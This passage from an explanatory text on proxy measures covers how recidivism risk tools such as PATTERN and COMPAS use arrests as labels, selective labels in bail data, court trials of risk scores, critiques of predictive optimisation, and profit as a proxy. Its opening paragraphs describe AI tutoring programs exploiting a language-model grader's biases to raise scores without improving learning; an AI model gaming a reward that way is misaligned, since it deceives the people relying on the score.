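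Children can find such weaknesses without expertise. In 2020 the technology site The Verge reported that software from Edgenuity had given a twelve-year-old American boy 50 out of 100 for his history answers within seconds of submission. His mother guessed that the software was looking for keywords. He began adding a string of relevant words to the end of each answer, and his marks rose to 100.

A marker built on a modern language model would probably detect a list of loose keywords or a paragraph repeated 37 times. But tutoring programs trained on a language model's scores search for ways to raise them much more persistently than a schoolboy would. If the language model consistently overrates some style of explanation, training will tend to find and reinforce that style, and the tutor's scores will improve whether or not pupils understand more.

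## Recidivism measured by arrests instead of crimes

Courts and prisons have no reliable way to check their records of *recidivism*, or reoffending, because the police never learn of many crimes and make no arrest for others. Developers of *risk-assessment tools*, which estimate how likely a person is to offend again, therefore use arrests, convictions or returns to prison as the label. These records can mislead even if nobody manipulates them, because they depend on what the police did as well as on what the offender did.

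### How statisticians build a risk score

Statisticians start with the records of people who left court or prison several years ago. According to an exhibit in the lawsuit *United States of America v. State of California et al*, a measure of recidivism needs a starting event (such as release from prison), a measure of failure (such as an arrest) and a follow-up period. The statisticians look for the characteristics that best predict failure and give each a number of points. They then divide the total scores into bands such as "low" and "high".

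The American federal prison system uses a tool of this kind called PATTERN, short for Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Under the First Step Act of 2018, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards earlier release for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programmes. Those in the minimum or low risk bands can earn another five days.

On PATTERN's general score for men, being under 26 adds 35 points and being over 60 adds none. Criminal history adds up to 40 points, while completing 11 or more programmes takes off 12. A 25-year-old (35 points) with a moderate criminal history (16), a high school diploma (−2), no need for drug treatment (−6) and zero on every other item scores 43. The medium band starts at 40, so he does not qualify for the extra credit. When he turns 26, his score drops to 36, which is low risk. Completing two programmes would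 also have made him low risk, because it takes off six points.

The cut-offs between bands are a policy decision. The attorney general changed the cut-offs for the general scores in April 2022, which reduced the tool's racial impact, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024).

The review tested PATTERN on 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. Within three years, 9.6% of men in the minimum band had failed by PATTERN's definition, compared with 31.4% in the low band, 58.9% in the medium band and 77.5% in the high band. A randomly chosen man who failed would have a higher score than a randomly chosen man who did not about 77.5% of the time. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, also found the tool highly predictive, though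 Labrecque and Hester are also consultants to the official reviews.

### What COMPAS and PATTERN count as reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial set of tools from equivant, formerly Northpointe. The company's software suite has modules for pretrial decisions, jail, probation, prison and parole (*Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core*, 2019). Northpointe developed the general recidivism scale on people awaiting sentence or starting probation. The label was any arrest within two years for a felony (a serious crime) or a misdemeanour (a lesser one). *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012) describes the same label for New York's version. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) defines a separate scale for violence.

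| Score | What counts as recidivism | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, general | Any arrest for a felony or misdemeanour | 2 years |
| COMPAS, violent felony (Michigan) | Arrest for a violent felony | 3 years |
| PATTERN, general | Any arrest, including for drunk driving but not for other traffic offences, or any return to federal custody | 3 years |
| PATTERN, violent | Arrest for homicide, sexual assault, robbery, assault, a weapons offence or other violence | 3 years |

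Under PATTERN's general label, an arrest for drunk driving counts the same as an arrest for murder. Someone who returns to custody for breaking the conditions of release may not have committed a new crime.

The current version of PATTERN in the official reviews is 1.3, which the Bureau of Prisons adopted in April 2022 after an earlier review found errors in scoring and coding. The newest review in the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* is from August 2024. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to manage the time credits. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that Michigan planned to start testing another kind of tool in some men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The tool, from the non-profit Recidiviz, predicts violence inside prison instead of recidivism. Officials expect its predictions to be about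 30% more accurate, but their announcement does not explain how they calculated this.

### How unequal arrest rates distort a score

Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups commit one further offence within two years. Police make an arrest for 40% of offences in the first group and 60% in the second, perhaps because more officers patrol where the second group lives.

| | First group | Second group |
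|---|---|---|
| People who commit another offence | 30% | 30% |
| Offences that lead to an arrest | 40% | 60% |
| People with a recorded arrest | 12% | 18% |

A model that predicts arrests accurately will rate the second group's risk 50% higher than the first's, although the two groups behave identically. A court that treats any score above 15% as high risk would apply that label to everyone in the second group and nobody in the first. Checking the model against new arrests will not reveal the mistake, since the new arrest rates will also be about 12% and 18%.

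The error can also hide a real difference. If 45% of the first group reoffended, police would arrest 18% of the group, and both groups would get the same score.

The distortion is smaller for people who offend often, because police have more chances to catch them. If every reoffender committed five offences, each with an independent 40% chance of arrest in the first group and 60% in the second, police would catch 92% of reoffenders in the first group and 99% in the second. The recorded rates would be 27.7% and 29.7%, close to each other and to the true rate.

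In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased because its false alarms were more common among Black defendants than white ones. Critics replied that a given score corresponded to a similar chance of recidivism in both groups. This dispute, the best known about COMPAS, did not address the difference between arrests and crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that much of the research that followed treated re-arrest as a true measure of reoffending.

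### Arrests compared with reported violence

Fogliato and colleagues tested how well arrests represent violent crime. They used reports that police in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016, and kept nearly 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. They calculated how many of these led to an arrest.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
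|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

Police arrested Black offenders at a lower rate than white offenders, the reverse of the common worry. Much of the difference came from where the crimes took place. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% of those in and around Nashville. Within each city, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, which lowered the state's arrest rate for Black offenders.

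Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violent crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. Police agencies may also record crimes differently, and any that leave out incidents without an arrest will have arrest rates that look too high. The FBI data cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

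Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where officers go looking for offenders. A developer cannot correct arrest labels with a single adjustment for race, because the adjustment would have to differ by offence and by place.

The type of crime affects the predicted risk even when there is no racial difference. Suppose two white men each have a 20% chance of committing one further violent offence, but one would commit rape and the other aggravated assault. At the arrest rates in the table, their chances of arrest are about 5% and 12%. A tool that predicts arrests would rate the potential rapist as much lower risk. Fogliato and colleagues recommend designing tools that either correct for this difference or predict only one type of crime.

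These arrest rates cover only crimes the police knew about. According to a national survey of victims, people reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. If half of the reported crimes led to an arrest, only about one in five of all violent crimes would. The same gaps affect a person's past record, which risk tools use as both an input and a label.

### Why extra information can make a score worse

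*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that extra information can make predictions worse under *label bias*, when the label differs systematically from the outcome that matters. Data scientists often assume that extra information cannot do harm, because a model can disregard whatever does not help. The paper's main example of harmful information is the neighbourhood where a person lives.

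For instance, imagine 1,000 people in a heavily policed area, where 60% of offences lead to an arrest, and 1,000 in a lightly policed area, where 40% do. In both areas, half the people are persistent offenders, who have an 80% chance of committing an offence in any two-year period. The other half are occasional offenders, with a 20% chance. Nobody commits more than one offence in a period. A developer wants to predict whether people with no arrest in the past two years will offend in the next two.

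| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| People with no arrest in the past two years | 700 | 800 |
| Persistent offenders among them | 260 (37%) | 340 (43%) |
| Chance of offending in the next two years | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Chance of arrest in the next two years | 25.4% | 18.2% |

A clean record is stronger evidence of good behaviour where the police catch more offenders. People with clean records in the heavily policed area are therefore slightly less likely to offend, but more likely to be arrested. Adding neighbourhood to the model will improve its predictions of arrests, but the model will then rank the two areas in the wrong order for offending. Without neighbourhood, it will give everyone in the table a score of 21.5%, which is still far too low but has a lower mean squared error against the true rates of offending.

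Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Among people who are alike on a model's other features, an extra feature may be associated with more arrests but less offending, or with fewer arrests but more offending. If the model's score changes linearly with that feature, leaving it out makes the predictions of offending more accurate. The usual advice to include every available feature is correct if the label's errors are all random and unrelated to the features.

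A developer can use data to check how a feature relates to arrests, but has to assume how it relates to offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. One model used age and the number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knew who had actually reoffended, the researchers simulated reoffending.

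The model without neighbourhood did better when people from heavily policed districts were assumed to offend less than otherwise similar people elsewhere, and the model with neighbourhood did better when they were assumed to offend sufficiently more. A court therefore cannot use the experiment to decide whether to include neighbourhood, but the experiment does show that better prediction of arrests is not enough to justify including it.

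Many common risk tools already leave out location, and it is not among PATTERN's 15 items. The problem could still arise with any other feature that affects how closely the police watch someone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that developers test whether their choice of features changes under a wide range of plausible assumptions about offending. If a better measure of the true outcome is expensive but obtainable, they recommend collecting it for a small sample.

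### People whose outcomes nobody observes

Arrest records also reveal little about people who had no opportunity to offend. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail decisions as an example. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the defendant may return for the trial, fail to appear or commit another crime. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out which of these would have happened. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes they can see.

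Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, but 50 of them have relatives in court who offer to supervise them. If released, 20% of these 50 would reoffend, compared with 60% of the others. The judge notices the relatives and releases only the defendants who have them. The court's data show a reoffending rate of 20% for people with this record, so a model trained on the data gives all 100 a score of 20%. If the court relies on the score and releases everyone, 40% will reoffend.

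*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes a mismatch in which the court wants a prediction for every defendant, but the model has learned only about people whom judges chose to release. The resulting error can also make people look more dangerous than they are. If judges have always detained members of some harmless group, the data include no released members whose good behaviour could prove the judges wrong.

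Differences between judges offer a partial solution. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The defendants whom only the lenient judges would release then provide evidence about similar defendants whom the strict judges detain. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that Kleinberg and colleagues used these differences in a study of bail decisions.

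This does not help with defendants whom every judge detains. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. When judges consistently refuse release in similar cases, some researchers fill the gap by assuming that the defendant would have failed. That is reasonable if the judges are right, but if they share a prejudice, the labels will reflect it.

PATTERN is less exposed to this problem because its developers use data on people leaving prison, and most federal prisoners eventually leave. Everyone in the 2019 group left before the prisons began using PATTERN in January 2020, but later groups include people who got out earlier because of their scores, or who took more programmes to lower them. Their arrests will partly reflect decisions that the tool influenced, which makes it harder to tell whether its original predictions were right.

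### Whether violent arrests or convictions are better labels

Some researchers accept that arrests in general are a poor measure of crime but defend using arrests for violence to measure violent crime. Police have less discretion over violent crimes than over minor offences, and the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches the mix that victims describe in national surveys. Fogliato and colleagues accept this evidence but reply that a match on average does not mean every violent offence is equally likely to lead to an arrest. That likelihood differs enough between Memphis and Nashville to matter for any tool that covers both cities.

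A label limited to violent recidivism also covers far fewer people. In PATTERN's 2019 group, 44.8% counted as general recidivists within three years, but only 17.2% as violent ones. Only 285 of the 5,157 women counted as violent recidivists, so the National Institute of Justice urges caution about the results for women. Rare outcomes are harder to predict. Among men with a medium or high general score, 68% were general recidivists, while only 32% of those with a medium or high violent score were violent recidivists.

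A court that cares about burglary and fraud would need another score for them. PATTERN's violent label also includes weapons offences, which need not involve hurting anyone.

Changing the label can reverse the apparent direction of bias. The National Institute of Justice found that Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men with the same general score to count as recidivists, but 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same violent score. The general score therefore overstates Black men's risk relative to white men's, while the violent score understates it. Both comparisons rely on recorded outcomes, so neither shows how the scores relate to actual crimes.

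A conviction is stronger evidence than an arrest, because it requires a guilty plea or a finding of guilt. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Recidivism Among Federal Offenders* (2016) followed people who left federal prison or began probation in 2005. Over eight years, police rearrested 49.3% of them and courts reconvicted 31.7%. Training data based on convictions would therefore label more than a third of those rearrested as not having reoffended. Some were probably innocent, and others had only broken the conditions of their supervision, which the Commission counted as a rearrest. But some had probably committed crimes that prosecutors could not prove or chose not to pursue.

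The Federal Bureau of Prisons is considering a change of this kind for PATTERN. The Bureau's *FBOP Partners with UC Berkeley* (2023) announced a project with the university on new ways to look at recidivism, and the National Institute of Justice hopes it will produce a label based on reconviction. The Institute thinks this might reduce some of the racial differences in PATTERN's predictions, but in August 2024 it did not know when the data would be ready.

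Whether using convictions instead of arrests would help depends on the source of the error. In the earlier example, both groups reoffended at 30%, but police arrested 12% of the first group and 18% of the second because they caught offenders at different rates. If courts convict half of the people arrested in each group, the recorded rates fall to 6% and 9%. The second group still looks 50% riskier than the first, and even more reoffending goes unrecorded.

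Suppose instead that police catch 40% of offenders in both groups, but also arrest six innocent people for every 100 members of the second group. The arrest rates are again 12% and 18%. If courts convict half of the guilty people arrested and clear all the innocent, the conviction rate is 6% in both groups, and the false difference disappears.

Arrest records can't show whether one group commits more crimes than another or is arrested more often for the same conduct. Conviction records alone can't settle this either, because courts might also convict the two groups at different rates for the same conduct. Surveys that ask people about their own offending could help, but Fogliato and colleagues note that most of them cover young people in particular places. A major one followed adolescents in Philadelphia and in Maricopa County, Arizona, and its findings may not apply to a 45-year-old leaving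 federal prison.

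## Bail and sentencing aims that a risk score leaves out

Even if arrest records were complete and accurate and a court could predict perfectly who would offend again, a judge would still have to decide what a sentence is for and whether prison is the best way to prevent the next offence.

### What sentencing and bail are for

Judges and legislators usually want a sentence to serve several aims at once:

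- *Desert*, or retribution, means giving offenders the punishment their crime and their degree of blame call for.
- *Deterrence* means discouraging other people, as well as the offender, from committing crimes.
- *Incapacitation* means preventing crimes by confining the person who would commit them.
- *Rehabilitation* means changing offenders so that they no longer want or need to offend.
- *Consistency* means giving similar sentences for similar cases.

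A prediction of reoffending is most useful for incapacitation. A judge who cared only about incapacitation would free a woman who had killed her abusive husband but would certainly never offend again, and lock up a 19-year-old shoplifter who certainly would. Few people would accept this, because killing is so much worse than shoplifting. The prediction is also little help with deterrence, which depends on how other people respond to the sentence.

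The same fact about an offender can be a reason for both a higher risk score and a lighter sentence. Young people reoffend more often, so PATTERN, the federal prison tool, gives them higher scores. But Stevenson and Doleac (2019) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. More accurate predictions would not resolve this conflict between risk and blame.

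Bail has narrower aims than sentencing because the hearing takes place soon after arrest, when the law still presumes the defendant innocent and there is nothing yet to punish. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) describes bail as an attempt to reconcile the defendant's freedom and presumed innocence with the need to protect the public and ensure that the defendant comes to court. A risk score can help with protecting the public and ensuring that the defendant appears.

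### What a judge needs besides the risk

A simple rule for bail is to detain a defendant if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the defendant will commit a new offence if released, *H* is the harm the offence would do, and *C* is the cost of detention to the defendant and everyone else. The rule assumes that detention would prevent the offence. Dividing both sides by *H* gives the threshold: detain if *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

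A risk score estimates only the probability that a defendant will commit a new crime if released. Suppose a judge detains a defendant when that probability, multiplied by the harm of a new crime, exceeds the harm of detention. If the harm of a new crime is 100 and the harm of detention is 20, the judge detains anyone with a risk above 20%. If the defendant is a single parent who would lose a job, the harm of detention might be 40, which raises the threshold to 40%. The judge would therefore detain the first defendant and release the second, even if both had a 30% risk.

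Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) put the cost of jailing a person at about $30,000 a year in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They add that detention harms families, makes conviction more likely and reduces later employment. A score that predicts re-arrest includes none of these effects.

With perfect prediction, the probability of a new offence, *p*, would be either 0 or 1. The judge would release everyone with a *p* of 0, but for the rest would still have to compare the harm of the offence, *H*, with the harm of detention, *C*. If the offence would be a minor theft with an *H* of 10 and detention had a *C* of 20, the judge should release the defendant despite knowing that the theft would happen.

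Some people would reject the rule altogether. They might think that the presumption of innocence forbids jailing a person for a predicted offence, however the harms of detention and release compare. For them, liberty limits what the court may do, so treating it as one good to be weighed against others misrepresents it.

### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail because its aims are narrow. Under New York law at the time, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, whereas judges in most states were also supposed to consider public safety.

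The data covered 758,027 defendants whom police arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a program to predict which defendants would miss a court date, based on their age, current charge and criminal record. The program combined many small decision trees. Each tree was a series of yes-or-no questions, and later trees corrected the errors of earlier ones. The researchers then tested the program on cases they had not used in training.

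Judges had released 73.6% of defendants, including nearly half of those in the riskiest 1%. Of the people they released from this group, 56.3% failed to appear. The judges might have known the risk but set a high threshold for detention, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict judges with lenient ones, who heard similar cases because courts assigned them almost at random. If strict judges only had a lower threshold, their additional detentions should have been the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges released. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their additional detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

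The researchers next simulated detaining people strictly in order of predicted risk. If the court detained as many people as before, failures to appear would fall by 24.7%. Alternatively, it could cut the share of defendants in jail by 42%, from 26.4% to 15.4%, without increasing failures to appear.

For New York, the paper uses "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear, so the 24.7%, which later writers often quote as a reduction in crime, is a reduction in missed court dates. Re-arrests would fall by 11.1%. In a national dataset of 151,461 people facing felony charges, where "crime" included re-arrest, the estimated reductions were smaller, at 18.8% in crime or 24.5% in jailing.

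In the simulation, the researchers assumed that judges always follow the program. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, based on similar people whom judges did release. Under their most pessimistic assumption about the detained defendants, 58% of the reduction in failures to appear remained.

### Were the judges pursuing other aims?

Kleinberg and colleagues worried that a program might beat judges at predicting missed court dates while doing worse on something else the judges cared about. They call this *omitted payoff bias*, and they looked for it in three ways.

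Judges might have tolerated missed court dates in order to detain violent people, so the researchers first checked other offences. The simulated policy also reduced re-arrests for violent crime by 15% and for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. A program that predicted those three crimes directly would have reduced re-arrests for them by 57.3%.

The researchers then compared the racial makeup of the two detained groups. Black and Hispanic people made up 88.9% of those whom judges detained and 90.1% of those whom the program would detain. When the researchers capped the number of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail at the judges' level, the program kept almost all of its benefit.

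The data did not include employment or family circumstances, so the third test was indirect. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, researchers gave eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges' decisions agreed with the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that if judges had already been balancing all their aims well, they would have ignored the new information.

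This last test is weaker than the other two. A judge might follow official guidelines to avoid blame if a released defendant commits a crime. That would change the judge's decisions without showing that the earlier ones were mistakes.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to imitate the judges, and it did better than the judges on a test that counts only missed court dates and detentions. The researchers take this as evidence that moods and irrelevant details make real decisions erratic. But a judge who sometimes released a risky defendant so that the defendant could look after a sick child would also do worse than the program on this test.

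The economist Ashesh Rambachan later developed a more general test, which UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied to the same New York data. It checks whether judges' decisions could result from accurate predictions and the judges' own preferences, perhaps with private information. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. This is stronger evidence of error than the Philadelphia experiment, because the test allows for aims that nobody measured. But the figure is a minimum, so it doesn't show how many of the other judges were also making mistakes and how many were pursuing other aims.

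Even if most New York judges do predict badly, the result would not carry over to sentencing. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves say it would be "foolish" to claim that predicting recidivism improves sentencing decisions, because deterrence, retribution and remorse also matter and nobody has measured them.

### What happened when courts used scores

#### Kentucky

In 2011, Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases there and found that judges changed the kind of bail they set but released only slightly more people. Failures to appear and crimes before trial rose. Stevenson found no change in racial disparities in detention after accounting for trends that differed across the state.

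The initial benefit also faded, with more than half of it gone by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores. The Intercept also describes a 2019 study that found Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson thinks judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

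#### Virginia

Virginia began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared people who were alike except that their scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for recommending diversion from custody. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So judges considered the scores, though they followed fewer than half of the recommendations for diversion.

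Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing changes over time among offenders who were eligible for the scores and those who were not. Low-risk offenders spent less time in custody and high-risk offenders spent more, so total incarceration for nonviolent offences stayed about the same. There was no robust evidence that recidivism fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges confine the right people. Judges also seemed to use the scores less as time went on.

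One explanation is that judges cared about youth as well as risk. The scores made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. Many judges evidently overrode high scores to spare young people. These overrides weakened the policy's effect on crime, but they were a mistake only if youth should not count in a defendant's favour.

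Stevenson and Doleac considered two other explanations. One was that prison made people more likely to reoffend, but the researchers found that it reduced recidivism for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that the predictions were too poor to help. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in recidivism, although it could separate many higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

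Racial disparities showed no detectable change statewide, but they grew in the courts that relied most on the scores. Black defendants there had higher scores on average and received harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much weight sentencing should give to youth, a question that cannot be answered with crime figures.

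Virginia's other score, for sex offenders, only authorised longer sentences, for people with high scores. Sentences for sex offenders nevertheless fell on average, which the score's designers did not intend. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended. The researchers suggest that a low score let judges be lenient with less fear of blame.

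#### Newer trials

More recent evidence comes from randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used bail tool based on age and eight facts about criminal history. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases in Utah that were randomly assigned to be decided with or without the PSA. The judges decided from paper files, without a hearing.

When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges who could not see the recommendation set cash bail about 80% of the time, compared with about 72% for judges who could. The tool therefore had some influence, but judges were still much harsher than it recommended.

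An earlier trial in Wisconsin had a similar result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that a judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and following the tool alone would have made them less accurate.

Judges elsewhere also often depart widely from recommendations. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges rejected release recommendations up to 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*. Detention fell sharply in New Jersey after a 2017 bail reform that included risk scores, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cautions that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of the reforms that accompany them.

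A score can also change which facts a judge considers important. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, some with a risk estimate and some without.

| Defendant | Chance of incarceration without a risk estimate | With a risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |

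Without the risk score, judges were more lenient towards the poorer defendant. They may have treated poverty as reducing blame when they had no score, and as a source of risk when they had one. If so, the score changed which aim they were pursuing as well as what they knew.

### Why a prediction does not show what would help

The rule for bail assumed that detention prevents the offence and that the only alternative is to do nothing. Suppose again that *H* is 100 and detention costs 20. A defendant with a 40% risk is above the 20% threshold, so detention is better than doing nothing, which has an expected harm of 40. But if drug treatment would cost 4 and lower the risk to 12%, its total expected cost would be 12 + 4, or 16, which is less than the cost of detention. The risk score of 40% doesn't measure whether treatment would work.

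Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups by what they would do under each of two decisions:

| Group | If released without cash bail | If the judge sets cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No arrest | No arrest |
| Preventable | Arrest | No arrest |
| Backlash | No arrest | Arrest |
| Hopeless | Arrest | Arrest |

A normal risk score estimates the chance of arrest without bail, so it doesn't distinguish defendants whose arrest bail would prevent from those who would be arrested either way. Suppose everyone in two groups of 100 defendants has a score of 40%. In the first group, 60 would not be arrested with or without bail, 35 would be arrested only without bail, and 5 would be arrested either way. In the second, 50 would not be arrested with or without bail, 10 would be arrested only without bail, 30 would be arrested either way, and 10 would be arrested only if bail were set,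 perhaps because they would lose their jobs while they tried to raise the money. Setting bail for everyone would reduce arrests from 40 to 5 in the first group but leave them at 40 in the second.

Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, because a judge makes only one of the two decisions. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by using values that add up separately over the possible decisions, so they need only the average arrest rate under each one. They can then compare policies while counting, for example, unnecessarily detaining a safe defendant as an additional loss. They have not yet built a tool for courts to use.

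Kleinberg and colleagues think bail avoids most of this difficulty because researchers already know how jail affects the chance of missing court, so the only unknown is what a defendant would do if released. This is nearly right for detention itself, since in Steging and Zbiegień's data from Pennsylvania, only 0.01% of cases in which a court denied bail ended in a failure to appear. But that knowledge doesn't help a judge choose between detention, treatment and a reminder about the court date, or predict what jail will do to a person's life after release.

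### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to *predictive optimisation*, which they define as using machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and then making decisions about those people based on the predictions. The definition excludes programs that apply a fixed eligibility rule or imitate human markers.

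They examined eight such systems, including COMPAS and tools for hiring, lending and child protection, and raised seven objections:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
2. The target may differ from what people care about.
3. The population may differ from the one in the training data.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict.
5. Errors may fall more heavily on some groups.
6. People may have no effective way to challenge a decision.
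7. People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

In some places, violent reoffending is reportedly less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), so the tool's thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people. Another risk tool, COMPAS, asks defendants whether they agree that some people need rough treatment to send them a message, and a defendant can easily guess the better answer.

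Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight systems. They argue that the problems come from the method itself, so better engineering cannot remove them without giving up what made the method attractive. Critics now have to prove harm one system at a time. Developers defend these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. If the systems usually fail by those standards, institutions should presume them illegitimate until the developer or the agency using them shows otherwise.

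They also argue that the method favours some aims over others. A court can use a prediction of re-arrest directly to decide whom to confine, but needs different evidence to decide who would benefit from rehabilitation. Relying on predictions may therefore push courts towards incapacitation without anyone having argued that it is the most important aim.

Judges without risk scores also make mistakes. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to disparate impact, meaning that judges treated defendants of different races differently even when their risk was the same. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, biased and often arbitrary. Several of their objections, such as the difficulty of predicting crime, apply to judges as well.

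Some critics of risk scores also question whether the tools predict better than people do. They cite an experiment in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice did as well as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated that experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms did better than people on the three other datasets they tested. The algorithms' advantage was larger when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get immediate feedback, so the results without it are probably closer to what happens in court.

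Better prediction does not answer the objection about aims, and the trials so far give little sign that it has led courts to better decisions. The trials also don't show that courts would do better without scores, since judges so often ignored them. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative were worse. They therefore disagree with supporters of these tools largely about who should have to compare a tool with the alternatives before a court starts using it.

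They propose several alternatives. An institution could choose at random among qualified applicants for a scarce benefit such as a college place, although they doubt this would suit bail. It could also return to simple published rules, which people can debate and challenge. If a defendant might miss a court date, the court could help them attend.

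## Profit, pricing algorithms and agents told to make money

Companies can measure their profit fairly accurately, whereas courts cannot count every crime. Accountants have some freedom over when to record a sale or how fast a machine loses value, and auditors check their choices. It is harder to determine who benefits from a higher profit, and how.

### What profit stands for

The economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* that executives work for a company's owners, who generally want as much money as possible. He wrote that an executive who spends company money on a social cause is in effect taxing the owners without having been elected, and that owners who care about the cause can give to it themselves. But his argument was conditional on the business obeying the law, respecting ethical custom and competing "without deception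 or fraud".

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), Michael Jensen argued that managers should maximise the long-run market value of the whole firm, including its debt. A firm can raise this year's profit by skipping maintenance or cheating customers, but it will probably be worth less later. Jensen also objected to asking managers to serve owners, workers, customers and neighbours all at once, because without a rule for trading one group's interests against another's, managers can justify almost any decision. Jensen thought maximising firm value would be best for society, provided there were no monopolies or external costs.

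Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) replied to Friedman in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. Suppose a factory could save $1 million a year by legally dumping waste in a river, and cleaning the river would cost $3 million. If the factory dumps the waste and pays out the $1 million, its owners can afford only a third of the clean-up. Owners who would give up $1 million for a clean river, but not $3 million, are worse off with the higher profit. Friedman's division of labour works only if owners can undo a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Where they can't, Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on what the company should do, though people who live by the river but own no shares would have no vote.

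Profit is therefore only a proxy for what an owner values if the owner also cares about the river, and it reflects what everyone else values only under certain conditions.

### When profit tracks social value

Suppose a bakery can make a loaf for $4, and six customers value a loaf at $10, $9, $8, $7, $6 and $5. Each customer buys if the price is no higher than the value they put on a loaf.

| Price | Loaves sold | Bakery's profit | Customers' gain | Total gain |
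|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 6 | $6 | $15 | $21 |
| $7 | 4 | $12 | $6 | $18 |

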